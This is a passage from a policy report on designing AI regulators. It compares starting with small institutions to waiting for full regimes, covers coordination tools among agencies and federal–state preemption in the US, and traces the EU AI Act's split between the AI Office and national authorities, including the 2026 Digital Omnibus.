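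The FDIC is also the best example of a small start that worked. It opened in January 1934 with a temporary scheme that insured each depositor for up to $2,500. Nine insured banks failed that year, after about 4,000 bank failures in 1933. Congress made the scheme permanent in 1935 and has repeatedly raised the limit to today's $250,000, several times the original sum after inflation. Depositors could see almost at once that the scheme worked, but an AI regulator that prevents a disaster will have no such obvious evidence of its success.

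### A joint telecoms regulator that stayed weak

European telecoms regulation began the opposite way, with a regulator in each EU country and no central body. In 2002 the European Commission set up an advisory group for the national regulators, and in 2007 it proposed a real European authority for the telecoms market. National governments and the European Parliament refused, and in 2009 they settled on BEREC, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications. The heads of the national regulators run it. It gives opinions that the Commission and the national regulators must take into "utmost account", but it can't fine a company or overrule a national decision.

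The Commission went on to propose a full-time chair for BEREC in 2013 and a full EU agency in 2016, but lawmakers dropped both ideas. In 2018 they let the Commission block a few more types of national decision, but only if BEREC shares its doubts.

The latest attempt is the Digital Networks Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026. It would let a company offer services across the EU after registering in one country, and would turn BEREC's support office into a larger Office for Digital Networks. BEREC would remain a board of national regulators. The Commission did not ask for a single European regulator this time. Even so, the Parliament and the national governments must approve this milder version.

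Banking supervision in Europe also began with a weak committee, in 2004, but that committee became an EU authority in 2011. In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's 120 or so largest banks. During the debt crisis, euro governments had found that one country's failing banks could threaten all of them, and they wanted common supervision before they would share the cost of rescues. Telecoms has had no such emergency, and high mobile data prices in one country don't endanger networks in another.

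BEREC has also been at a disadvantage because the people who would lose power if it grew have a say in whether it grows. Thomas's industry body for AI would have a similar problem, since its members would have a say in nearly everything except the computing threshold.

### What a delay costs

A small institution can do good immediately but cause harm in the long run if it makes lawmakers feel that the problem is solved. A simple illustrative model shows how to weigh the two effects.

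Suppose that a minimal core gives a benefit of *b* a year starting now, and a full regime would give a larger benefit, *B* a year. If lawmakers held out for the full regime, it would start after *T* years. If they create the core first, the full regime arrives *d* years later than that. By the time it opens, starting small has produced b(T + d), while holding out has produced Bd. Starting small is better when b(T + d) is greater than Bd, which rearranges to:

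bT > (B − b)d

If the core is worth 30% of the full regime and the full regime is four years off, starting small is better as long as it delays the full regime by less than 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7 years. The table gives the longest delay worth accepting, in years.

| Value of the core | Full regime 2 years off | 4 years off | 8 years off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the full regime | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
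| 30% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

A core institution that provides only a tenth of the full regime's value is not worth creating if it delays the full regime by even a year. The case for starting small therefore depends on the core being reasonably strong from the start, which is a reason to worry about plans that give it no power over anyone.

The model weights every year equally, which is doubtful for AI. If the value of oversight doubles each year as AI systems become more capable, the core's early years count for little and the delay falls in the most dangerous period. With a core worth 30% and a four-year wait, the longest acceptable delay then shrinks from 1.7 years to about six months.

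Other assumptions in the model favour holding out. One is that the full regime would arrive on time if lawmakers refused a smaller one, and nothing in Congress's record justifies that confidence. If there were only an even chance of getting the full regime at all, holding out would be worth 3B on average over ten years, the same as a 30% core that never grew.

Starting small could also bring the full regime sooner, because a working core trains examiners, develops tests and gives Congress evidence on what to regulate. If the full regime came a year early, the gain from starting small would rise from 1.2B to 1.9B. There is no sign that this happened in chemicals. Twenty-five years passed between the asbestos ruling, which exposed the law's weakness, and the reform, although nobody can say how much of that wait the weak law caused.

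### What made growth happen

Crises have produced most of the growth described here, but they are a poor basis for planning, since the purpose of an AI regulator is to prevent them. After a crisis, lawmakers also tend to fix the last problem, working quickly from whatever proposals are available. A small incident can have the same effect as a large one if it is public and embarrassing enough. The break-in at the Medicare portal, for example, led Australia to announce a new regulator. Mandatory incident reporting may therefore matter for growth as well as safety, because people can't respond to incidents they don't know about.

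Dates written into a law can force its subject back onto the agenda when there is no crisis. The EPA's power to charge fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) was due to expire on 30 September 2026. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) describes drafts, published by both chambers of Congress by March, that would renew that power and revise the law. The renewal created an opening for broader changes, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026). Those changes could weaken the law as well as strengthen it, and environmental groups feared that the drafts would weaken reviews of new chemicals. As the midterm elections approached, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fees only to 11 December, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

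A review date with no penalty attached is weaker still. The Commission promised a revision of REACH by the end of 2022 and had not proposed one three years later. The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia argues that whoever controls the timing of reform can delay or prevent gradual change, which fits this case. The nine-year limit in ARI's plan would be harder to ignore, but opponents could get their way by doing nothing, and Mahoney and Thelen's work suggests that inaction is the most likely outcome in a system with many vetoes.

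Delegation lets an institution grow without new legislation. REACH originally required the chemicals agency to check at least 5% of registration files. The Commission could change that figure by a simplified procedure, and it raised the minimum to 20% in 2020 after complaints about the quality of the files. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which the regulator could only raise, leave no room for such growth. But an administration can also use full discretion to cut back, as the EPA's plan to narrow its evaluations shows. ARI's one-way rule on risks and standards protects growth but makes mistakes hard to undo, for instance if a feared danger turns out to be imaginary.

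Whether any of these powers gets used depends on money. Premiums from banks fund the FDIC, so it doesn't need a vote in Congress each year. The EPA's fees pay for only about a quarter of its programme for new chemicals, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026), and those fees are up for renewal in six days. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks Congress may still renew them before the new members arrive in January. Fee income can also fall on its own. The European agency's income from registrations dropped after the last deadline in 2018, and it relied more on the EU budget afterward.

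A separate source of money doesn't guarantee an institution's safety. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't depend on Congress for money each year. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, and the Bureau's own leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees before litigation delayed them. Social Security, the American public pension, has been safer. Mahoney and Thelen cite research by Alan Jacobs that Franklin Roosevelt financed it with workers' contributions to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later the same arrangement protected it from conservatives who wanted to cut it, because millions of people felt that they had paid for their pensions. Thomas's levy on computing power would give an AI regulator a steady income, but the companies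 paying the levy would be more likely to want it cut than to defend it.

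## How separate regulators are tied together

Congress seldom closes agencies, so the United States will probably keep several bodies overseeing AI even if it creates a strong new one. The average American law already gives authority to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, doubt that mergers solve the problems of shared authority. Congress put more than 40 bodies into the Department of Homeland Security after the September 2001 attacks, yet disputes over who investigates drug smuggling continued. They argue that if the financial regulators were merged, their disputes would simply continue within the new agency.

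Supporters of parallel bodies would rather make separate agencies cooperate. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with coordination. Two agencies may work closely together or ignore each other, whether or not they have the same job. The main tools for coordination differ mostly in who can refuse to cooperate.

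| Tool | What it requires | Who can refuse | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | One agency runs a shared process | Any agency that must still give its approval | The lead can't overrule the others |
| Joint rules | Several agencies adopt the same text | Each of them | One holdout stops the rule |
| Information-sharing agreement | Agencies pass on certain data | Either side, in practice | Officials neglect it, or secrecy laws block it |
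| Council of regulators | Agency heads meet, look for shared risks and vote | Members who receive only advice | It sees a danger that it can't act on |
| Mutual recognition | Each regulator accepts the others' approvals | A regulator that loses trust in another | One lowers its standards or makes a mistake |
| Floor on local rules | States meet the federal minimum and may add to it | No state | Firms must follow many stricter versions |
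| Ceiling on local rules | States add nothing to the federal rules | No state | The federal rules prove too weak and states can't fill in |

### Lead agencies, joint rules and recognition

In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land, because it was frustrated by how long they took. The next year nine agencies signed an agreement that confirmed the department as lead. The agreement had little effect because each agency kept its power to refuse a permit, so companies still went from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 gave the lead to the departments that manage the land, set timetables and created a single record of evidence. In 2024 the Energy Department was writing new rules to speed up these permits.

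If Congress made CAISI the lead agency for AI, CAISI could arrange one set of tests for a model that hospitals and banks both wanted to use. But it couldn't make the medical regulator accept the results unless the law gave the results some force.

Freeman and Rossi describe how Congress can give agencies more or less say over each other's decisions. The EPA "may consult" other agencies before it registers a pesticide, but this adds almost nothing to what it could already do. When the EPA writes pesticide regulations, it must publish the comments it receives from the Agriculture and Health Departments along with its replies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must follow other agencies' recommendations on hydroelectric dams unless they conflict with the law. For some rules on coal waste, the Interior Department needs the EPA's consent.

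The FRONTIER Act creates only a weak tie, because the Secretary of Commerce can overrule the Under Secretary's advice on stopping a model. If the Secretary also had to publish the advice and respond to it, as the EPA must, outsiders could see when the Secretary had overruled the technical staff for political reasons.

Joint rules bind every agency that signs them, and they are rare. Freeman and Rossi count 139 among the 3,572 federal rules of 2010, or 3.9%. One joint rule that year set standards for cars. Carmakers had faced fuel-economy rules from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in miles per gallon, planned greenhouse-gas rules from the EPA in grams per mile, and California's own greenhouse-gas limits, which 13 other states had adopted. The two federal laws also conflicted on enforcement, because a carmaker could pay a fine to the traffic agency instead of complying, but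 not to the EPA.

Staff at the EPA and the traffic agency pooled their data and wrote the rule together. Each agency kept its own computer model of costs, though the traffic agency used the EPA's research to correct parts of its model. The major carmakers promised not to sue, which fits Kalmenovitz and colleagues' finding that jointly written rules cost firms less.

A joint rule fails if one agency won't sign it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, required six agencies to write a joint rule on bonuses at large financial firms by 2011. Some of them proposed the rule again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve and the SEC, and it is still not final.

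California joined the car agreement through mutual recognition. It treated any car that met the federal standards as meeting its own, so manufacturers could sell the same cars everywhere. In 2018, when the first Trump administration was planning weaker federal standards, California said it would not treat cars built to them as meeting its own. The next year the administration revoked the state's permission to set its own limits.

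Recognition also passes on the first regulator's mistakes. Aviation authorities around the world relied largely on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews before letting the plane fly again. Countries that accepted CAISI's tests of an AI model would save the time of scarce experts, but they would also miss whatever CAISI had missed.

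### Sharing information without sharing mistakes

Agencies most often coordinate through a memorandum of understanding, a short agreement that courts generally won't enforce. About 15 federal agencies had a role in food safety, with 71 agreements among them, but in 2008 government auditors still found the coordination ineffective. An order from Congress doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Dodd-Frank required FERC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to agree by January 2011 on how to share data and handle their overlapping authority over energy trading, but they didn't sign until January 2014.

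Regular informal meetings can coordinate regulators better than written agreements. For 25 years, officials from several departments met over lunch to compare notes on writing regulations, and Freeman and Rossi credit the group's success to its informality and institutional memory. New AI offices have not had time to develop such routines. They also hold information that companies supplied in confidence, so Congress would have to decide what CAISI may share with a state attorney general or a foreign government.

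Close cooperation can weaken the case for having several examiners at all, which is that they make different mistakes. Recall that three mediocre bodies, each missing 30% of dangers, together miss 7.4% when a fifth of their misses share a cause. Suppose that using the same data, contractors and methods raises the shared fraction to half. They then miss:

0.5 × 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.3)³ = 15.3%

Cooperation would have to cut each agency's own miss rate from 30% to about 15% just to undo this harm. Better information might do that, but shared conclusions probably wouldn't. Agencies could reduce the problem by exchanging incident reports and raw evidence immediately but withholding their verdicts until every agency has reached its own.

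Some agencies should stay independent of each other. The workplace safety regulator OSHA writes rules and inspects employers, while a separate commission hears employers' challenges. Few people would trust those hearings if OSHA and the commission discussed each case beforehand. An AI regulator's testers and its appeals body need the same separation.

### A council of regulators

Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which looks for dangers to the whole financial system that individual regulators might miss. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal regulators and an independent insurance expert.

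The council can recommend that a regulator tighten its rules, and the regulator must either do so or explain in writing why not. It can also designate a non-bank company whose troubles could threaten financial stability, which puts the company under Federal Reserve supervision. Designation requires two-thirds of the votes, including the Treasury Secretary's. The council has designated four companies.

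| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council voted to release it |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council released it after it had sold much of its business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council released it, although it had grown |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court overturned the designation |

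All four designations have ended, and the council has not designated another non-bank firm under this power. Eight payment and clearing systems that it designated in 2012 under a different part of the law still have that status.

GE Capital is the best evidence that the designation power worked. The company became smaller and less dependent on short-term borrowing, and the council then removed its designation. Prudential's release is harder to defend on those grounds. It came under a new administration that disliked designations, and no company can be designated without the agreement of the Treasury Secretary, whom the president appoints.

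In the MetLife case, Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but had instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and studied the consequences. The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018. Members from other fields had outvoted the council's insurance expert, who voted against designating either MetLife or Prudential.

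A council that picked out AI developers for stricter supervision could lose in court for similar reasons. A judge might ask how likely a company's model was to cause a catastrophe, and no regulator can yet answer that with much confidence.

The council's recommendations have had some influence. In 2012 the SEC's commissioners couldn't agree on reforms to money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council then published proposed recommendations, and the SEC adopted its own reforms in 2014. Investors rushed to withdraw from some of the funds again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to intervene.

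The Government Accountability Office reported in February 2016 that financial regulation was still fragmented and overlapping. It noted that designation addresses risks from single companies, while the council can only make recommendations about risks from activities that many companies share. It asked Congress to consider simplifying the structure and giving the council powers that match its task, but Congress has done neither.

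AI also poses shared dangers of this kind. If dozens of companies build products on the same openly published model, a flaw in it affects them all, and stricter supervision of any one of them won't remove it. A council could spot the pattern, but some member would need the authority to act on it. The EU's AI Act sets up a council, the European AI Board, in which each member state has a seat.

Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, worries that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate may insulate them from the president and blur who is responsible. *Slaughter* has reduced the risk of insulation but created the opposite risk. The president can now dismiss most of the regulators who would sit on an American AI council, so its members might all give the same opinion.

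### Floors and ceilings

Preemption settles conflicts between federal and state rules by law instead of by negotiation. A federal floor lets states demand more than the federal rules, while a ceiling bars them from doing so. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines. That supports having a federal rule, but not barring states from adding to it.

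President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) reports that the order aims for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order can't displace state laws by itself, but it told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The administration has also directly pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

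The White House needs Congress to go further, and in March 2026 it asked for a law preempting state AI rules that impose "undue burdens" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill had also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

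The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published as a draft in June 2026, offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws, and victims could still sue. The freeze would have covered the three frontier safety laws and a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

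The line between development and use is blurry. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm sounds like a rule about use, but a company might have to retrain the model to obey it. Lawyers would have argued for much of the three years over which side such rules fell on.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan presented the draft as a way to make the best state rules national standards. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far but thought that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

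The FRONTIER Act of July limited the federal ceiling on state rules to three subjects, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the new bill after opposing the June draft, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets.

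In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. California's own law allows up to $1 million for a violation, however long it lasts. California could therefore impose larger penalties on a company that kept breaking the rules, but it couldn't write a new rule when it found a danger that the federal ones had missed. The planned SAFE AI Act would leave states that power because it is meant to set minimum standards.

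### One incident under both rules

If Congress had enacted the reporting rule in the June draft, a large developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a company discovers an incident that both laws cover and that puts nobody in immediate danger.

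| | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Report due to New York | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | None |
| Report due to the federal government | 16 March | 16 March |
| If New York has heard nothing by 5 March | It can seek a penalty | It has to wait |

Under the floor, the company would probably send the same report to both governments by 4 March, since it would have to finish the report by then anyway. New York's deadline would in effect become the national one. Companies object that legislators who answer only to New Yorkers would be setting rules for everybody. Under the ceiling, New York's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal report but might get it 12 days later than state law would have required. If the president had signed the draft on 1 January 2027, the freeze would end on 1 January 2030, and New York's deadline would probably apply again unless the state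 had repealed it.

A difference in deadlines is a small burden for the company. It would be a much larger burden if a state refused to allow a release until an outside examiner had tested the model. Under a floor, the company would have to pass the test or keep the model out of that state, while a ceiling that covered testing would prevent the state from enforcing the requirement. A floor doesn't protect every state rule. If a state told a company to publish a test result that federal law kept secret, the company would have to follow the federal law.

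Mortgage lending shows what can happen when federal rules are weak and states can't impose stricter ones. In 2004 the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from most state laws against abusive mortgages. The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar later compared states that had such laws with states that didn't. They found that in states with these laws, national banks made more loans with penalties for early repayment after the exemption, and competing lenders responded with more loans that had other risky features. Congress narrowed the Comptroller's power to override state law in 2010, after the mortgage collapse.

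That episode isn't evidence against limiting paperwork, because Congress could limit forms and definitions while setting only a minimum for safety duties. Companies would then argue, however, that a new safety duty was really a new form.

### Britain's forum

In July 2020, Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to coordinate their work without creating a new regulator or overriding any existing one. The Financial Conduct Authority became a full member the next year. The forum has a small staff and no legal powers, so any member can ignore it.

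The forum has produced joint research on algorithms, and its members have published joint statements on areas where their laws overlap, such as online safety and data protection. Its most practical product was the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that opened in April 2024 with £2 million from the government. A company with a question that crossed several regulators' fields could get one informal answer from all four. In October 2025 the forum asked businesses about the regulatory problems they expected with AI agents.

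A House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 that Parliament give the forum a legal basis and an independent chair, but the government declined. The regulators of medicines and workplace safety are not full members, so the forum covers only some of the areas that the 2023 white paper left to existing regulators. The white paper also planned a legal duty for regulators to take account of its AI principles, but Parliament never enacted that duty.

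A test came in January 2026, when people used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real women and children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images spread. It couldn't investigate how the separate Grok service made them, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every kind of chatbot. In February, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and Grok's developer, xAI. It could investigate how Grok made the images because data protection law applies to almost any company that processes personal data. The forum may have made it easier for the two regulators to talk, but this power came from data protection law. The government then promised to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content.

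Britain has no dedicated regulator for frontier models. The AI Security Institute tests them with the companies' agreement and has no legal power to demand access. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but none has passed. Ministers have since put more effort into loosening rules. In October 2025, for example, they proposed an AI Growth Lab where companies could try out products under relaxed regulations. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced bills in 2023 and 2025 to create an AI authority that would look for gaps between the existing regulators, but neither became law.

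## The European Union's AI Act as a test of both designs

Britain left AI to its existing regulators and never set up a central body, whereas the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses both designs. It makes an office in Brussels responsible for some of the rules and authorities in 27 countries responsible for the rest. The Act is the closest thing to a side-by-side trial of the two designs, although the Brussels office and the national authorities had very different jobs.

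### Who does what

The Act separates models from systems. A model is the trained engine, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, and a system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems, and those rules depend on what the system is for. The Act bans a few uses, attaches heavy duties to high-risk ones such as hiring, and requires some other systems only to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.

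| Body | Task | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, a unit of the Commission | General-purpose models and, since August 2026, some systems | Documents, tests, changes, withdrawal from sale, fines |
| National market surveillance authority | Systems already on the market | Documents, tests, changes, fines |
| National notifying authority | Approving the organisations that examine some high-risk systems before sale | Only what those organisations do |
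| Fundamental rights bodies, such as data protection authorities | Existing rights laws, where high-risk AI is involved | Access to documents |
| European AI Board | Advice and coordination between countries | Nothing |
| Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts | Alerting the AI Office to dangerous models | Nothing |

The AI Office is only an observer on the European AI Board, the council of national representatives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, members compared their experience of market surveillance and the banned practices. They also agreed to elect future chairs for two-year terms. Decker's *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union* treats the Board as a polycentric system inside a larger hierarchy. That seems right, because the countries can adjust to one another there but can't settle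 a serious dispute.

The Commission settles disputes between national authorities. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes what happens if, for example, Spain's authority takes a high-risk system off the market. Spain notifies the other countries and the Commission, any of them may object, and the Commission then decides whether Spain's measure was justified. Vincent Ostrom wanted a polycentric system to have shared rules and a way to resolve conflicts. The Act provides both, but it does so by putting one participant above the others.

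The AI Office is less independent than the national authorities are supposed to be. The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, while the AI Office belongs to the Commission's directorate for digital policy and answers to politicians. Uuk, citing the New York Times, notes that in the autumn the commissioners were still undecided about tightening AI regulation because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences of acting alone.

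### How fast each part was ready

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study on AI-Regulation.com, found a week before the deadline that 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law and that 13 had not announced any authority. It gives three general causes of the delay: disputes among ministries and agencies over who would get the powers (as reportedly happened in France), slow parliaments (as in Luxembourg), and elections (as in Germany).

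By March 2026, the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight countries. On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the designations, counted nine countries with both required authorities. Twelve more had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had none of these.

The figures of eight and nine measure different things, and only five countries are in both counts, so the difference does not show progress. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, but those countries had not finished naming authorities by the tracker's standard. Denmark, Finland and Hungary were missing from the Commission's list even though their legislation was already in place.

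Germany has since joined the countries that are ready, bringing the total to at least ten. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July and gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms and energy networks, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). The figure in December may be higher, because the lower house of Poland's parliament had passed a bill in June and several other countries had drafts under way.

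It may also be lower in practice, because a country can name authorities without assigning anyone to supervise rules that companies must already follow. The tracker counts Denmark as ready because a 2025 law named three authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that on 6 August 2026, four days after the Act's transparency rules took effect, the Danish ministry responsible said it was still choosing who would supervise them. The government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March.

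The central part of the system started on schedule. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

### Two thousand authorities, or fifteen

The figure of about 2,000 AI regulators in the EU comes from CMS, which took it from a published list of market surveillance authorities. Most of them are offices that already check whether products meet EU law, rather than AI regulators in the ordinary sense. The checks cover 38 categories, from medical devices and toys to crystal glass and tyre labels. The list includes Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The reasoning is that an office that checks a product will also have to check any AI in it.

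The 2,000 are offices that might one day encounter an AI system in their own field. CMS concludes that each could interpret the Act differently, and it worries that all of them could, under certain conditions, demand a high-risk system's source code. Few are likely to try, because an inspector of lifts, for example, has no use for the powers until lifts contain high-risk AI, and the rules for AI in regulated products don't apply until August 2028. CMS separately counts another 208 fundamental rights bodies.

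Ireland's government chose in September 2025 to give the job to 15 existing bodies. Euronews (2025) described the country as one of the few that were fully ready. A new National AI Office was due to open by August 2026 to coordinate the 15 bodies. Finland also divided the work among existing agencies, including those for energy, transport and medicines. Cyprus gave all of the work to its communications commissioner.

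| If every EU country followed | Total market surveillance authorities |
|---|---|
| Cyprus | 27 |
| Ireland | 405 |
| The average implied by the list of 2,000 | About 2,000, or 74 per country |

The numbers differ mainly because one count includes only the bodies a government names for AI, while the other includes every regional office that enforces product law. Neither count measures how many people work on AI, because an office with one AI specialist counts the same as an office with none.

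The tracker gives little evidence that countries choosing a single authority finished sooner. Ireland, with fifteen authorities, missed the deadline by only a few weeks, and Finland's decentralised law took effect in January 2026. Portugal chose a single authority in September 2025 but had still not identified its notifying authority by June 2026.

Differences in how officials apply the Act now matter more than differences between national laws. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half simply apply the Act.

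### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and its central enforcement provisions applied from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

The Omnibus moved two kinds of AI system from the national side to the AI Office. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or another company in the same group, makes both. The other is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, the EU's label for services with at least 45 million monthly users there. For these systems the AI Office is now "exclusively competent", in the words of the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. National authorities keep several exceptions to the first category:

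- AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- AI that helps to run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply
- certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide
- AI used in the administration of justice

The original Act had already given the AI Office powers over a system when one company made both the system and its model, but CMS warned that the boundary would sometimes be hard to find. The Omnibus made these powers exclusive, extended them to company groups and platforms, and spelled out what the AI Office may do. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. They can also accept a company's promise to change its conduct and make that promise binding.

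National authorities lost the power to act on these systems themselves. If one of them suspects a breach, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, the same phrase EU telecoms law uses for BEREC's opinions, and has four months to say whether it will act. This leaves a national regulator much like the FDIC at Washington Mutual, which could see the trouble but had to persuade another regulator to deal with it. Giving the AI Office exclusive power prevents contradictory rulings, but it also means no second examiner can act when the AI Office doesn't.

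The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies moving supervision of chatbots to Brussels by coherence, clarity and the wide reach of these systems. It adds more generally that supervision should not produce overlaps or inconsistent interpretations. Its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, a large part of the Act, include the lateness of national authorities and technical standards, but it doesn't name the national delays as the reason for centralising supervision of chatbots.

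The public record contains little about who resisted the shift. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, but the package also delayed the high-risk rules and banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, so a vote against it may not have been a vote against the shift. Twenty-one governments sent comments on a draft in February, according to a working document of the Council of the EU (2026), which shows interest but not necessarily opposition. The exceptions are a better clue. The compromise of 7 May kept law enforcement, border control, courts and finance in national hands, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and governments guard their authority closely in these fields.

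Governments conceded on AI in eight months what they have refused in telecoms for two decades, probably because little stood in the way. Telecoms regulators were established bodies with staff and a say in the negotiations, whereas two-thirds of the countries had not finished naming the AI authorities that were about to lose the work.

The AI Office, a central institution, grew without a disaster prompting it. The Commission proposed the expansion eight months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Office's remit widened on the day it first gained enforcement powers, so lawmakers can't have been rewarding its enforcement record.

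### One chatbot, two dates

Suppose a company trains its own general-purpose model and sells a chatbot built on it. A man in Vienna and a woman in Rome both believe that the chatbot exploits their elderly parents' confusion and causes the parents serious financial harm. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that does this.

On 1 June 2026, the woman in Rome could complain to Italy's national cybersecurity agency, which the government had named as the market surveillance authority. The man in Vienna had no such authority to complain to. Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator had an AI service desk, but the country had not appointed an authority to enforce the Act. The AI Office had some power over the chatbot because one company made both the chatbot and its underlying model, but the complaint procedure led to the national authorities.

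On 1 September 2026, both of them can complain directly to the AI Office through its online tool. If the woman still writes to the Italian agency, the agency can no longer take up the case itself, but it can pass on a request to the AI Office. If the AI Office receives the request on 1 September, it has until 1 January 2027 to reply, and it may reply only that it intends to investigate.

The result changes with small changes to the facts.

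| The chatbot | Who handled it on 1 June | Who handles it on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the company that made the model | National authority, with the AI Office also able to supervise | AI Office |
| Sold by a sister company of the model's maker | National authority | AI Office |
| Sold by an unrelated firm that pays to use the model | National authority | National authority |
| Sold by the model's maker as part of a medical device | National authority | National authority |
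| Built by an unrelated firm into a very large platform | National authority | AI Office |

The Omnibus clearly helped the man in Vienna if his case falls in the first row, but not if it falls in the third. He probably can't tell which row applies to him, since chatbot users seldom know who made the underlying model.

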